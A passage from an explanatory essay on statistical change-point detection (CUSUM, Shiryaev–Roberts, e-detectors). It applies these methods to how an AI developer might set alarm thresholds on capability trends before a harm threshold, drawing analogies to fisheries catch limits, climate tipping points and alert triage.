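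If *ρ* shrinks towards zero, Shiryaev's rule turns into one that needs no such choice. S. W. Roberts proposed the same rule independently in 1966, and it carries both names:

$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting point of the change, while CUSUM keeps only the most likely one. For the ten readings, this sum, *R*, is 1.6 after the fourth, 37 after the seventh, 53 after the ninth and 163 after the tenth.

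Its mean time to false alarm is at least the alarm level *A*. As long as nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio of a reading averages exactly 1, so *R* grows by 1 per reading on average. The average value of *R* at a false alarm therefore equals the average number of readings taken. Since *R* is at least *A* at that moment, the average number of readings is also at least *A*. The true figure is higher because *R* usually overshoots the level. For a one-spread jump, a level of about 56 is enough for a mean time of 100 readings.

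### Which rule is best depends on how one measures delay

No rule has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change, so theorists have to choose which delays to judge a rule by, and different choices lead to different rules.

If the change point is random and the developer knows *ρ*, Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay of all rules whose chance of a false alarm is at most a given limit. This holds provided that the alarm value can be set so that the rule's chance of a false alarm exactly equals the limit.

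In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging detection rules by their average delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the worst moment and follows the most misleading run of readings. This criterion requires no assumption about when the change comes. Among rules with a given mean time to false alarm, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay. Lorden proved this in the limit of very rare false alarms, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it holds exactly.

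Moshe Pollak thought that criterion too pessimistic, and in 1985 he suggested taking the worst moment for the change but averaging over the readings before it. No general solution is known for this version. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) lists how close the known rules come to the best possible delay as false alarms become rare. The plain Shiryaev–Roberts rule stays within a constant number of readings of it. If *R* starts from a well-chosen positive number instead of zero, the gap shrinks toward zero. The plain rule is exactly optimal in another setting, where the alarm restarts after every false alarm and the real change comes only after many of them.

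Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures*, explain that Lorden's worst case suits a change whose cause depends on the readings, while Pollak's suits one whose cause does not. For example, Lorden's would suit a change that occurs because a developer, disappointed by the latest scores, adds computing power to training.

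In practice, the choice of rule matters less than the amount of theory suggests. Moustakides and his co-authors computed delays for a jump of a tenth of a spread and a mean time to false alarm of 1,000 readings. The plain Shiryaev–Roberts rule took an average of 298 readings to detect a change that came at the start and 181 to detect one that came late. With a head start for *R*, the average was between 196 and 203 for every change time they listed. They also cite earlier work in which another popular method, a moving average that gives recent readings more weight, had delays about 23 percent longer than CUSUM's.

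### How long detection takes

One approximation covers all of these rules when false alarms are rare:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log(\text{mean time to false alarm})}{D}$$

Here *D* is the information per reading, the average evidence that one reading gives once the change has happened. For a jump of *δ* spreads, it is *δ*²/2. The figure follows because the alarm level has to be about the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, and the sum climbs towards that level by *D* per reading. Tze Leung Lai proved that no rule can beat this figure in the limit.

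For a one-spread jump and a mean time of 100 readings between false alarms, the formula gives a detection delay of 4.6/0.5, or about 9 readings. If the readings are record-setting AI models and a new one appears every seven weeks, detection takes about 64 weeks.

That rough figure is too high. An alarm level of log 100, or 4.6, guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least 100 readings, but the actual mean at that level is about 630. The lower level in the worked example is enough for a mean of 100, and with it CUSUM detects the jump in about six readings, or ten months. The table compares the rules for three sizes of jump, all with a mean time to false alarm of 100 readings. The CUSUM column uses a standard correction for how far the sum overshoots the alarm level.

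| Size of jump | Each reading judged alone | CUSUM tuned to that jump | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a spread | 29.5 readings | 14.8 | 36.8 |
| One spread | 10.8 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Two spreads | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Accumulating evidence halves the delay for small jumps but barely shortens it for large ones. The formula is least accurate for small jumps. In the case Moustakides and colleagues computed, it gives a delay of 1,380 readings, while their rules needed between 175 and 300. Evidence for such a small jump builds up so slowly that even a false alarm takes a long time to develop, so an alarm level far below the logarithm is enough to keep false alarms rare.

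The formula is better at predicting how much reducing false alarms adds to the delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule for a one-spread jump with *ρ* at 1 percent. When the chance of a false alarm was 12 percent, the average delay was 6.9 readings. Cutting that chance more than 20,000-fold, to about 6 in a million, raised the average delay to only 27.6 readings. When false alarms were already rare, each further tenfold cut added about 4.5 readings to the delay.

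A factory that measures a part every minute can easily wait 4.5 readings to detect a change. A developer who gets a reading every seven weeks would have to wait seven months, which is too long to keep the same standard. Under that standard, false alarms come every 100 readings on average, which for the developer is more than 13 years. If the developer accepts one every 20 readings, or every 2.7 years, CUSUM detects a one-spread jump in about 3.4 readings, or 24 weeks.

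Reducing the noise helps more. If a better test halves the measurement spread, a jump that was as large as the spread becomes twice as large as it, and the detection delay falls from six readings to about two with no extra false alarms.

### When the change is gradual

A jump is the easy case. If progress speeds up, the indicator leaves the old trend line slowly, and the early readings hardly differ from unchanged ones. Suppose that the average deviation grows by *c* spreads with every reading. The *k*-th reading after the change then carries information (*ck*)²/2, and *n* readings together carry about

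$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{(ck)^2}{2} \approx \frac{c^2 n^3}{6}$$

The alarm rings roughly when this total reaches the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, so

$$n \approx \left(\frac{6\,\log(\text{mean time to false alarm})}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

This calculation extends the jump formula by the same reasoning and is just as rough. With a mean time of 100 readings, a drift of a quarter of a spread per reading takes about 7.6 readings to detect, or about a year if readings come every seven weeks. A pace that rose from three doublings a year to four would produce a drift of about this size.

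Because of the cube root, the delay depends less on the size of a drift than on the size of a jump. Halving a jump makes the formula's delay four times as long, but halving the drift makes it only 1.6 times as long. Raising the mean time to false alarm from 100 readings to 1,000 adds only 50 percent to the delay for a jump and 14 percent for a drift.

The size of the gap at the time of the alarm also matters. After 7.6 readings of this drift, the indicator is 1.9 spreads above the old trend, so time horizons are nearly twice as long as the developer expected. A drift of one spread per reading takes only three readings to detect, but by then the gap is three spreads. A faster change is therefore detected sooner, but only after a larger gap has opened.

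Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) study the general form of this problem in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*. In their model, all readings before the change have the same distribution, but each reading after it may have a different distribution, which may also depend on when the change began. A drift fits this model because a reading's expected value depends on how long the drift has lasted.

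CUSUM's one-line update no longer works for such a change, because it needs the evidence in a reading to be the same whenever the change began. The developer has to keep a separate sum for every possible starting point and watch the largest. A small spreadsheet can handle this for a few dozen readings.

A developer who doesn't want to design a separate rule for gradual drift can use the CUSUM for a one-spread jump. Without noise, a drift of a quarter of a spread per reading would push its sum past the alarm threshold of 2.84 at the seventh reading. The rule therefore works fairly well for a drift of this size, even though it is meant for a sudden jump.

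### Repeated looks and anytime-valid tests

People who don't use these rules often run an ordinary significance test on all the data so far after each new model, and sound the alarm if the result is significant at the 5 percent level. But the 5 percent false alarm rate applies to a single test at a time fixed in advance. Testing after every reading and stopping at the first significant result gives about a 19 percent chance of a false alarm within ten readings, or 40 percent if each test uses only the newest reading. Frequent testing makes a simple threshold alarm go off early for the same reason, since each test gives noise another chance to trigger it. As tests on the accumulated data continue, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100 percent.

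An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate no matter how often one checks the readings or when one stops. It works like a bet in which a developer starts with one dollar and, after each reading, multiplies the money by the likelihood ratio. If nothing has changed, the ratio averages 1, so the bet is fair and the expected amount stays at one dollar. A fair bet that starts at one dollar and can't go below zero has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Veeravalli and Banerjee give the general result as Kolmogorov's inequality. The developer can therefore check the money after every reading and sound the alarm at 20 dollars, with at most a 5 percent total chance of a false alarm.

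Statisticians call such a running score an *e-process*. The definition requires only that the score is never negative and that, if nothing has changed, it averages at most 1 whenever one decides to stop. The score need not be a likelihood ratio, which helps when the distributions are unknown. Suppose older models succeed on at most 30 percent of a set of tasks. The developer multiplies the money by 1.7 after each success and by 0.7 after each failure. This bet is exactly fair at a 30 percent success rate, and it doesn't assume a bell curve. If a new model succeeds half the time, and the outcomes are independent, the money reaches 20 dollars after about 34 tasks.

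A single bet has the same weakness as Wald's test. It loses money during a long stretch without change, and must win that money back after a change occurs. To avoid this, we can place a new one-dollar bet at every reading and add up the money in all the bets. If nothing has changed, the total averages at most one dollar per reading. A score with this property is called an *e-detector*. Sounding the alarm when the total reaches 100 dollars guarantees an average of at least 100 readings before a false alarm.

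When the bets use likelihood ratios, the total is the Shiryaev–Roberts number *R*. The e-detector therefore keeps the short proof of the Shiryaev–Roberts rule and applies it to bets that require much less knowledge. It guarantees only a mean time between false alarms, so a developer who keeps restarting it will keep getting false alarms, but at a controlled rate.

### Programmes with few readings

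For a testing programme that may last only 20 readings, the probability of a false alarm before the end is a more useful measure than the mean time to false alarm. When readings are independent, false alarms arrive almost at random, so a mean time of 100 readings gives about an 18 percent chance of a false alarm within 20 readings.

*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) limits the chance of any false alarm before the programme ends. It also replaces average delay with *latency*, the number of readings within which the alarm sounds with a chosen high probability. Both measures suit a developer better than the classical ones. A developer with a six-month lead time wants to know how likely the alarm is to sound in time, and the average delay can be short even when some alarms come very late.

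They point out that with any fixed alarm level, the chance of a false alarm tends to 1 as the programme gets longer. Their CUSUM therefore has an alarm level that rises with the logarithm of the number of readings, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below the chosen limit however long the programme runs. They also prove a lower bound on the latency of any rule. Both this bound and the latency of their own rule grow with the logarithm of the programme's length.

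The guarantee makes detection slow in a short programme. With a limit of 10 percent on false alarms and a reasonable choice of the formula's free constant, the alarm level at the tenth reading is 6.7. A one-spread jump adds half a unit of evidence per reading, so it would take more than 13 readings to reach that level, even if the level stopped rising. The rule is strict because it treats the programme's length as unknown. A developer who plans for 20 readings can instead use a fixed level of about 3.4, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 10 percent and gives an average delay of about seven readings.

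### When nobody knows the distributions

All the delays given so far are for a developer who knows how readings behave before and after the change. Being wrong about how they behave after it adds little delay. A CUSUM tuned to a jump of one spread takes about 16 readings to detect a jump of half a spread, compared with 15 for one tuned to half a spread.

Mistakes about the level before a change are far worse than mistakes about the level after it. If the predicted trend line is half a spread too low, unchanged readings look like readings after a half-spread jump, and the mean time to false alarm falls from 100 readings to 16. An error of a quarter of a spread, equal to 9 percent of the time horizon, reduces it to about 35.

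An error in the slope of the trend is worse still, because its effect grows with every reading. METR's estimates of the recent trend include 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. Suppose the true pace has always been 4.1 and a developer takes 2.8 as the old trend. The deviations then rise by about 0.35 spreads per reading, and the alarm goes off after about six readings even though the pace never changed.

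The usual remedy is to estimate the unknown averages from the readings. For each possible change point, the method fits one average to the readings before it and another to those after it, then compares the fit with that of a single average for the whole series. The largest improvement in fit is the generalised likelihood ratio. On the ten readings of the worked example it is 1.4, whereas the CUSUM, which was given both averages, reached 3.8. Most of the evidence is lost because four readings are too few to estimate the normal average well.

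Huang and Veeravalli show that a detector of this kind can still limit false alarms over the whole programme, but only with a very high alarm level. For a 10 percent limit, their formula gives a level of about 36 at the tenth reading. Their bound on latency also requires a stretch of readings that are certain to come before the change. For a one-spread jump in a programme of 20 readings, the formula gives a stretch of about 320. The proof requires that many, though a practical detector might work with fewer. Even so, the theory provides no useful guarantee for a programme with a few AI models a year without some assumption about the old trend.

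*Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) aims for a detection rule that remains optimal when the distribution after a change varies with time and is not precisely known. This is the realistic case for an accelerating indicator, though the old trend is also uncertain.

### When errors are correlated

The rules above multiply likelihood ratios, which assumes that the errors in different readings are independent. If one high reading tends to follow another even when nothing has changed, the rules count the same error several times. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.5 and halves with every further step, the noise in a long sum of readings has three times the variance it would have with independent errors. For the CUSUM of the worked example, this cuts the mean time to false alarm from 100 readings to very roughly a dozen.

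The mean time to false alarm also becomes less informative when readings are not independent. Independent readings produce false alarms at a nearly constant rate, so the mean describes the whole risk. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky warn that with other data, false alarms may cluster in some periods. They describe an alternative measure, the highest chance of a false alarm in any window of a given length. A developer could use a window of one year, the period over which it plans its releases.

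If the pattern of correlation between readings is known, a CUSUM can account for it by basing each reading's likelihood ratio on the probability of that reading given the earlier ones. Lai showed that this kind of CUSUM is still the best possible in the limit of rare false alarms. But estimating the pattern takes more data than estimating an average, and a dozen AI models are too few to do it.

Errors shared by all the models cancel out of the deviations as long as the test stays the same. A new set of tasks with a different shared error shifts every later reading, and a CUSUM reacts to this shift as it would to a real jump. The developer can avoid this false alarm by running some older models on the new tasks and recalculating the trend line before testing the next model.

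## Where to put the alarm when the trend and the harm threshold are uncertain

The detection rules above trigger an alarm when an indicator leaves its old trend. They won't trigger if the indicator follows that trend all the way to the harm threshold, so the developer also needs a level at which to start building safeguards. It can work out this level by weighing the harm from starting too late against the downsides of starting too early.

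### The margin formula

Suppose the alarm rings at a reading of *A*. The true indicator is then *A* − *ε*, where *ε* is the measurement error. It keeps rising at the true trend *B* for the lead time *L*, until the safeguards are ready. If the true harm threshold is *H*, the safeguards are late by

$$D = A - \varepsilon + BL - H$$

doublings. A negative *D* means that they are early. Let each doubling of lateness cost *C*ₗ and each doubling of earliness cost *C*ₑ.

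Now lower *A* slightly. If the alarm would have been late, this saves *C*ₗ per doubling, and if it would have been early, this adds *C*ₑ. Lowering the threshold pays until the chance of being late has fallen to *C*ₑ/(*C*ₗ + *C*ₑ). If all the errors are independent and follow bell curves, that happens at

$$A = h - bL - z\,s, \qquad s^2 = s_m^2 + L^2 s_b^2 + s_h^2$$

Here *h* and *b* are the best estimates of the harm threshold and the trend. The three variances come from measurement noise, the trend and the harm threshold. The number *z* is the normal quantile at *C*ₗ/(*C*ₗ + *C*ₑ), so a standard normal variable falls below *z* with that probability. The margin is *bL* + *zs*, which is the expected rise during the lead time plus an allowance for the three sources of uncertainty.

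Weather forecasters use the same result. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) considers somebody who pays a fixed price per unit of protection and suffers a fixed loss per unit left unprotected. The level of protection with the lowest expected total cost is a quantile of the forecast, and the ratio of price to loss determines which one. Two people with the same forecast but different ratios can therefore be right to choose different levels of protection.

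The result depends on the penalty growing in proportion to the error. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) notes that if the penalty instead grows with the square of the error, the best single number to plan for is the mean of the forecast. If errors in either direction were penalized equally, planning for the mean would leave no allowance for uncertainty.

### The running example

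As before, the trend is three doublings a year, the lead time is six months and the measurement spread is half a doubling. Suppose the trend has a spread of 0.8 doublings a year, which puts METR's faster estimate of 4.1 about 1.4 standard deviations above the assumed trend. Suppose also that the best estimate of the harm threshold is still 32 hours, but with a spread of two doublings, so the developer thinks there is about a two in three chance that the true threshold lies between 8 and 128 hours. No one has measured this spread. It represents the ordinary case in which people can say only roughly how capable a dangerous model would be.

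If lateness is ten times as costly as earliness, the quantile is at 10/11 and *z* is 1.34. The total spread is

$$s = \sqrt{0.5^2 + (0.5 \times 0.8)^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{0.25 + 0.16 + 4} = 2.1$$

and the margin is 1.5 + 1.34 × 2.1 = 4.3 doublings, or 17 months of trend. The alarm threshold is a time horizon of about 1.6 hours, a twentieth of the estimated harm threshold. Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, would have been well past it.

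| What changes | Margin in doublings | Margin in months | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3 | 17 | 1.6 hours |
| No measurement noise at all | 4.2 | 17 | 1.7 hours |
| Trend known exactly | 4.3 | 17 | 1.7 hours |
| Lead time cut to three months | 3.5 | 14 | 2.8 hours |
| Uncertainty about the harm threshold halved | 3.1 | 12 | 3.8 hours |

Even a perfect test would hardly move the alarm, because the uncertainties combine as squares. Uncertainty about the harm threshold contributes 4 of the total variance of 4.41, or 91 percent, while measurement noise contributes 6 percent. A developer would therefore gain much more from research into how capable a model must be to do serious harm than from a more precise test. Such research, for example trials in which amateurs attempt safe practice tasks, could postpone the alarm by nearly five months at the same risk.

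The expected loss from the best possible alarm is also proportional to *s*. Removing all the noise cuts this loss by 3 percent, while halving the uncertainty about the harm threshold cuts it by 43 percent.

Even this early alarm is late one time in eleven, by about four months on average. On average, the safeguards are ready 11 months before anyone needs them. The extra margin is justified because an alarm with a margin for the lead time alone would have more than twice the expected loss.

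### Other cost ratios and trends

| Cost of lateness relative to earliness | Chance of being late | Margin in doublings | Margin in months | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1.5 | 6 | 11.3 hours |
| 3 times | 25% | 2.9 | 12 | 4.2 hours |
| 10 times | 9% | 4.3 | 17 | 1.6 hours |
| 100 times | 1% | 6.4 | 26 | 23 minutes |

Nobody knows the true ratio for a dangerous AI model, but a moderate mistake does limited damage. If the true ratio is 10, a developer who assumes 30 has an expected loss 10 percent above the minimum, and one who assumes 3 has an expected loss 29 percent above it. So a developer who is unsure should lean towards the higher figure.

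*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) finds a similar pattern for bridges. The best warning threshold is fairly high when direct and indirect costs are comparable, and it falls as direct costs make up more of the total. It also changes when new damage data arrive. An AI developer should likewise recalculate its alarm threshold when it learns more about the trend or the harm, although a developer that can revise its own threshold can also raise it for convenience.

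An alarm has no use when intervening costs too much or too little compared with the outcome it is meant to prevent. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018) tested alarms that prompt staff to intervene in a business process that seems to be going wrong. When intervening cost as much as the bad outcome, the cheapest policy was never to sound the alarm, and when the bad outcome cost far more, the cheapest policy was to sound it every time. An alarm system can reduce costs only if the cost of the outcome, multiplied by the share of it that the intervention prevents, exceeds the cost of intervening.

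The margin formula leaves out the share of harm that the safeguards stop. If they stopped only half, the effective ratio would fall from ten to about five, and the margin to about 3.5 doublings. Weak safeguards therefore justify a later alarm. This result is uncomfortable, and it is a good reason to check that the safeguards work before relying on the formula.

A faster trend increases the margin in doublings but shortens it in time. The margin is 3.8 doublings, or 23 months, at two doublings a year, and 4.8 doublings, or 14 months, at four. A long lead time has a larger effect. The trend's contribution to the spread is the lead time multiplied by 0.8, so if the response took two and a half years, the trend would contribute as much as the harm threshold. For a response that slow, such as building a new secure data centre, the developer would need a good estimate of the trend as well as of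 the harm threshold.

### A margin in legal use

American fisheries managers have applied a formula of this kind since Congress tightened the law in 2006. Scientists estimate the overfishing limit, the catch above which a stock is being fished too hard. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fishing off the west coast, then picks a probability called P*, the acceptable chance that the permitted catch exceeds the true limit. There is no lead time in this calculation, so only the allowance for uncertainty remains:

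$$\text{permitted catch} = \text{estimated limit} \times e^{-z\sigma}$$

where *σ* is the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale and *z* is the normal quantile at 1 − P*.

Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011) estimated *σ* for this rule in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*. The standard error that individual assessments reported for stock size averaged 18 percent, but estimates from successive assessments of the same stock varied by 37 percent. For Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied stocks, 15 assessments put the 1985 spawning stock anywhere from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. Each team made its own choices about the model and the data, and its error bars did not include the uncertainty from those choices.

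With the larger figure and a P* of 0.40, the permitted catch is 9 percent below the estimated limit. If the council had chosen P* by weighing the harms of catching too much and too little, 0.40 would imply that it considered catching too much only 1.5 times as bad as catching too little by the same proportion. If it had considered catching too much ten times as bad, the permitted catch would be about 38 percent below the estimated limit.

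Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019), in *Leveraging scientific uncertainty in fisheries management*, explain that P* may never exceed 0.5, so uncertainty cannot justify a catch above the best estimate of the limit. The council also doubles the assumed uncertainty for stocks with limited data and quadruples it for those with the poorest data. At a P* of 0.40, the resulting cut below the best estimate is 9 percent for well-studied stocks, 17 percent for stocks with limited data and 31 percent for those with the poorest data. Their method, which compares forecasts of the limit itself, mostly gave a larger uncertainty than the council's figure for well-studied stocks.

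The fixed steps correct for a problem that Ralston and colleagues describe. When scientists know little about a species, they have to fill in more of the model with assumed values, which the calculation treats as certain, so the stated uncertainty is often smaller for the species they know least about. An estimate of an AI harm threshold could easily have the same fault. A team that assumes a particular kind of attacker and weapon may give a narrow range, and a second team with other assumptions may give a different narrow range. The spread between teams is therefore a better guide to *s*ₕ than the range from any one team.

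### Where the formula fails

The first weakness is the cost of lateness, which the formula charges by the doubling. A catastrophe may do all its damage as soon as the indicator crosses the harm threshold. Let a late alarm cost a fixed amount *K*, however late it is. The best *z* then satisfies

$$\frac{K}{s}\,\varphi(z) = C_e\,\Phi(z)$$

where *φ* and *Φ* are again the density and cumulative probability of the bell curve. The left side is what a slightly larger margin saves by making lateness less likely, and the right side is what it costs in earliness. If *K* equals the cost of 100 doublings of earliness, the margin is 6.6 doublings. If it equals 1,000, the margin is 8.3. For a loss so large that people refuse to put a price on it, no cost ratio exists, and the developer has to choose an acceptable chance of being late directly, as the fishery council does.

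The shape of the error curve matters when the acceptable chance is very small. Suppose the total error has the same standard deviation of 2.1 doublings but follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with much fatter tails.

| Acceptable chance of being late | Margin with a bell curve | Margin with fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 4.3 doublings | 3.6 |
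| 1 in 101 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| 1 in 1,001 | 8.0 | 13.9 |

Fat tails reduce the margin at a risk of one in eleven, because more of the probability is close to the centre, but they add almost six doublings, or two years, at one in a thousand. No data on AI harm could distinguish these two curves, so a developer's claim of a one-in-a-thousand risk depends mostly on an assumption about tails.

The formula assumes that the indicator passes the alarm threshold at a steady pace, but a new training method could raise it by several doublings from one model to the next. In the running example, the allowance for uncertainty is 2.8 doublings. If one model scores just under 1.6 hours and the next is three doublings better, the trend will reach the estimated harm threshold in about five months, which is less than the lead time. Testing finished models more often would not help, because there are none to test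 between the two. The developer would have to test partway through training, or start work on safeguards before training a model it expects to be much better.

The indicator may also stop tracking the danger. If a developer trains its models on tasks like those in the test, the readings rise faster than the danger does. The opposite error is worse. People outside the company may build tools that make the same model more dangerous, which lowers the harm threshold without changing the model's readings. If the threshold halves each year, the gap closes at four doublings a year instead of three, and the margin has to allow for the faster rate. A larger *s* can't fully correct for this, because the error drifts in one direction.

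Finally, the response to an alarm may change the trend. If the developer stops training better models as soon as the alarm goes off, its indicator doesn't rise during the lead time, and the margin falls to 2.8 doublings. A pause costs more than building safeguards, though, which lowers the cost ratio. At a ratio of three, the margin is 1.4 doublings and the alarm threshold is about 12 hours. A pause by one developer doesn't hold back its competitors, so this smaller margin suits only dangers that come from that developer's own models. A pause also makes the alarm harder to evaluate, because if the indicator never reaches the harm threshold, no one can tell whether the alarm was false or the pause worked.

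### Learning the threshold while approaching it

The analysis so far keeps the developer's belief about the harm threshold fixed, but each model that people use without disaster is evidence that the threshold is higher. Research on the economics of climate tipping points (temperatures beyond which the climate changes irreversibly) covers this kind of learning most fully.

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, added a tipping point to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. The policymaker knows that the tipping point may lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper limit of 4.27°C of warming, with equal probability. Each year without a tipping event rules out the temperatures already reached. The chance that a rise from *T* to *T′* crosses the threshold is therefore

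$$\frac{T' - T}{4.27 - T}$$

In the model, as long as the threshold has not been crossed, the risk of crossing it in the next tenth of a degree rises as the world warms. The risk is 2.8 percent at the starting temperature of about 0.7°C, 5.6 percent at 2.5°C and 10 percent at 3.3°C. It rises because each temperature reached safely is ruled out, which narrows the range where the threshold could still lie and makes each remaining temperature more likely.

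The same happens in the running example. These are the chances that the next doubling crosses the harm threshold, given that the indicator has reached the first figure without crossing it:

| Next doubling of the time horizon | Chance of crossing the harm threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 2% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 5% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 10% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 18% |
| 16 to 32 hours | 28% |

A developer that has safely reached 8 hours can correctly raise its central estimate of the threshold from 32 hours to about 42. But its safe record so far is a poor reason to relax, because the next doubling is still almost twice as risky as the last one.

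Including the strongest tipping points in the climate model raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 a tonne of carbon dioxide to between $13.50 and $14, and lowered peak warming from 3.3°C to between 2.8°C and 3.0°C. Most of the effect came from the policymaker's ability to change the odds of crossing a tipping point. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), the published version of the work, adds that the possibility of tipping raises the tax more strongly over time. An extreme dislike of unknown probabilities added only another 6 percent to the 2015 tax for a tipping point of middling strength. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) also found that this dislike raises the tax.

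One of their results seems to contradict the margin formula, in which more uncertainty means an earlier alarm. When they made the threshold more uncertain by raising the upper limit from 4.27°C towards 9°C, the best policy became weaker.

Both results follow from the same quantile rule. If lead time and noise are ignored, an alarm with a ratio of ten belongs at the level where there is a one-in-eleven chance that the harm threshold is lower. A wider bell curve with the same centre puts more probability at low levels, so the alarm moves down. Raising only the upper limit of a flat distribution leaves less probability at low levels, so the alarm moves up, from 1.05°C to 1.48°C. Before lowering an alarm because experts disagree more, a developer should check whether the new opinions place the threshold lower or higher.

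Lemoine and Traeger also ask when to stop warming. If temperature responded at once to emissions, the best policy would hold it at the highest level known to be safe for most of a century, because only further warming would bring new risk. In the real climate, warming lags behind emissions, so holding temperature at that level isn't worth the cost. A developer can stop training better models overnight, so in this respect it's closer to the case where temperature responds at once, while an industry with many competitors is closer to the real climate.

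The analysis so far assumes that harm appears as soon as the indicator crosses the threshold. Liski and Salanié (2020), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, think this assumption fits most real cases badly. In their model, crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe after a random delay. They compare the situation to that of a skater on thin ice, who may hear the first crack and still have time to turn back.

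When harm takes time to appear, its absence so far is weaker evidence that the indicator is still below the harm threshold, especially if the indicator has risen quickly. Suppose harm takes a year to appear on average, for instance because criminals need that long to make use of a new model. Suppose also that the developer initially sees a 16 percent chance that the threshold lies below 8 hours. If the indicator reaches 8 hours at three doublings a year with no harm, that chance falls only to 12 percent. At one doubling a year it would fall to 8 percent, because harm would have had more time to appear. If the indicator stayed at 8 hours for a year after the fast rise and there was still no harm, the chance would fall to 5 percent.

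Liski and Salanié show that if the damage grows with the level when the catastrophe arrives, it can be best to step back while waiting and advance again after a quiet period. If the damage is the same at every level, stepping back doesn't help, and the planner may even keep advancing. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall the model once anyone has been able to download its weights.

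### Who has to prove what

The margin formula produces a number, but many real decisions depend on a single study of one model. One rule is to act only if the study shows danger. Another is to act unless the study rules danger out, which is how a rule-out test works. A study too weak to show danger or rule it out would lead to action only under the second rule.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it raises amateurs' success rate on a hard practice task by 20 percentage points or more. The developer gives 20 people the model and another 20 only the internet. Seven people succeed with the model and four without it, a difference of 15 points. With groups this small, the standard error is about 14 points, and a 90 percent confidence interval runs from −8 to +38 points.

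The interval extends far below 20, so the study hasn't shown danger and the first rule doesn't trigger the alarm. But it also extends far above 20, so the study hasn't ruled danger out and the second rule does trigger it. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be 10.4 to 19.6, which rules danger out, so neither rule would trigger the alarm.

The two rules have very different error rates. These are the chances that each one sets off the alarm, with standard errors of 14 and 2.8 points:

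| True effect of the model | Rule | 20 people per group | 500 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points (dangerous) | Act when danger is shown | 18% | 97% |
| 30 points (dangerous) | Act unless danger is ruled out | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| None (harmless) | Act when danger is shown | 0.1% | Nearly 0% |
| None (harmless) | Act unless danger is ruled out | 58% | Nearly 0% |

With the small trial, the first rule misses a dangerous model four times out of five, and the second stops a useless one more often than not. The large trial nearly removes both problems for these two models. It helps less when a model's true effect is close to the limit. A model with a true effect of 15 points, which is below the limit, would still trigger the second rule 44 percent of the time.

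The rules also give developers different incentives. A developer who wants to release its model does best with a small study, or none, under the first rule, but has to pay for a good one under the second. The fishery council's steps also reward good studies, since a fleet whose stock is poorly studied loses up to 31 percent of its catch instead of 9. But the second rule may require proof of safety that developers can't afford. If nobody can run a trial of 1,000 people for every new model, the rule will stop many harmless models, and the people who lose out will press for exemptions.

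Each rule implicitly assumes a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which concerns staff who sort through cybersecurity alerts, puts the break-even probability at the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If the developer had no view about the model before the trial, "unless ruled out" at the 5 percent level means acting when the chance of danger exceeds 5 percent, which is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. "When shown" means waiting until the chance reaches 95 percent, which is right only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. Probably no one would openly defend the second ratio for a catastrophic risk.

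If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the chance that the true effect exceeds 20 points reaches 9 percent. That chance is 36 percent after the small trial, so the developer should act, but under 4 percent after the large trial, so it shouldn't. The cybersecurity framework also includes a rule to forward an alert slightly below the break-even point if its probability is itself very uncertain.

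### One alarm or a ladder

A single alarm uses the same threshold for every response, but the margin formula gives a different margin for each one because responses differ in cost and lead time. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues treat a choice of how much protection to buy as a long series of yes-or-no decisions, one for each additional unit, each with its own threshold. Graded alarms apply this idea with a few large steps.

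Three responses in the running example differ in how much worse it is to be late than early. Research into the harm threshold is cheap, so we assume being late is 100 times as bad as being early, with a lead time of six months. Building safeguards keeps its ratio of ten. A pause in training is expensive but takes effect at once, so we give it a ratio of three and no lead time.

| Response | Margin in doublings | Alarm threshold |
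|---|---|---|
| Research into the harm threshold | 6.4 | 23 minutes |
| Building safeguards | 4.3 | 1.6 hours |
| Pause in training | 1.4 | 12 hours |

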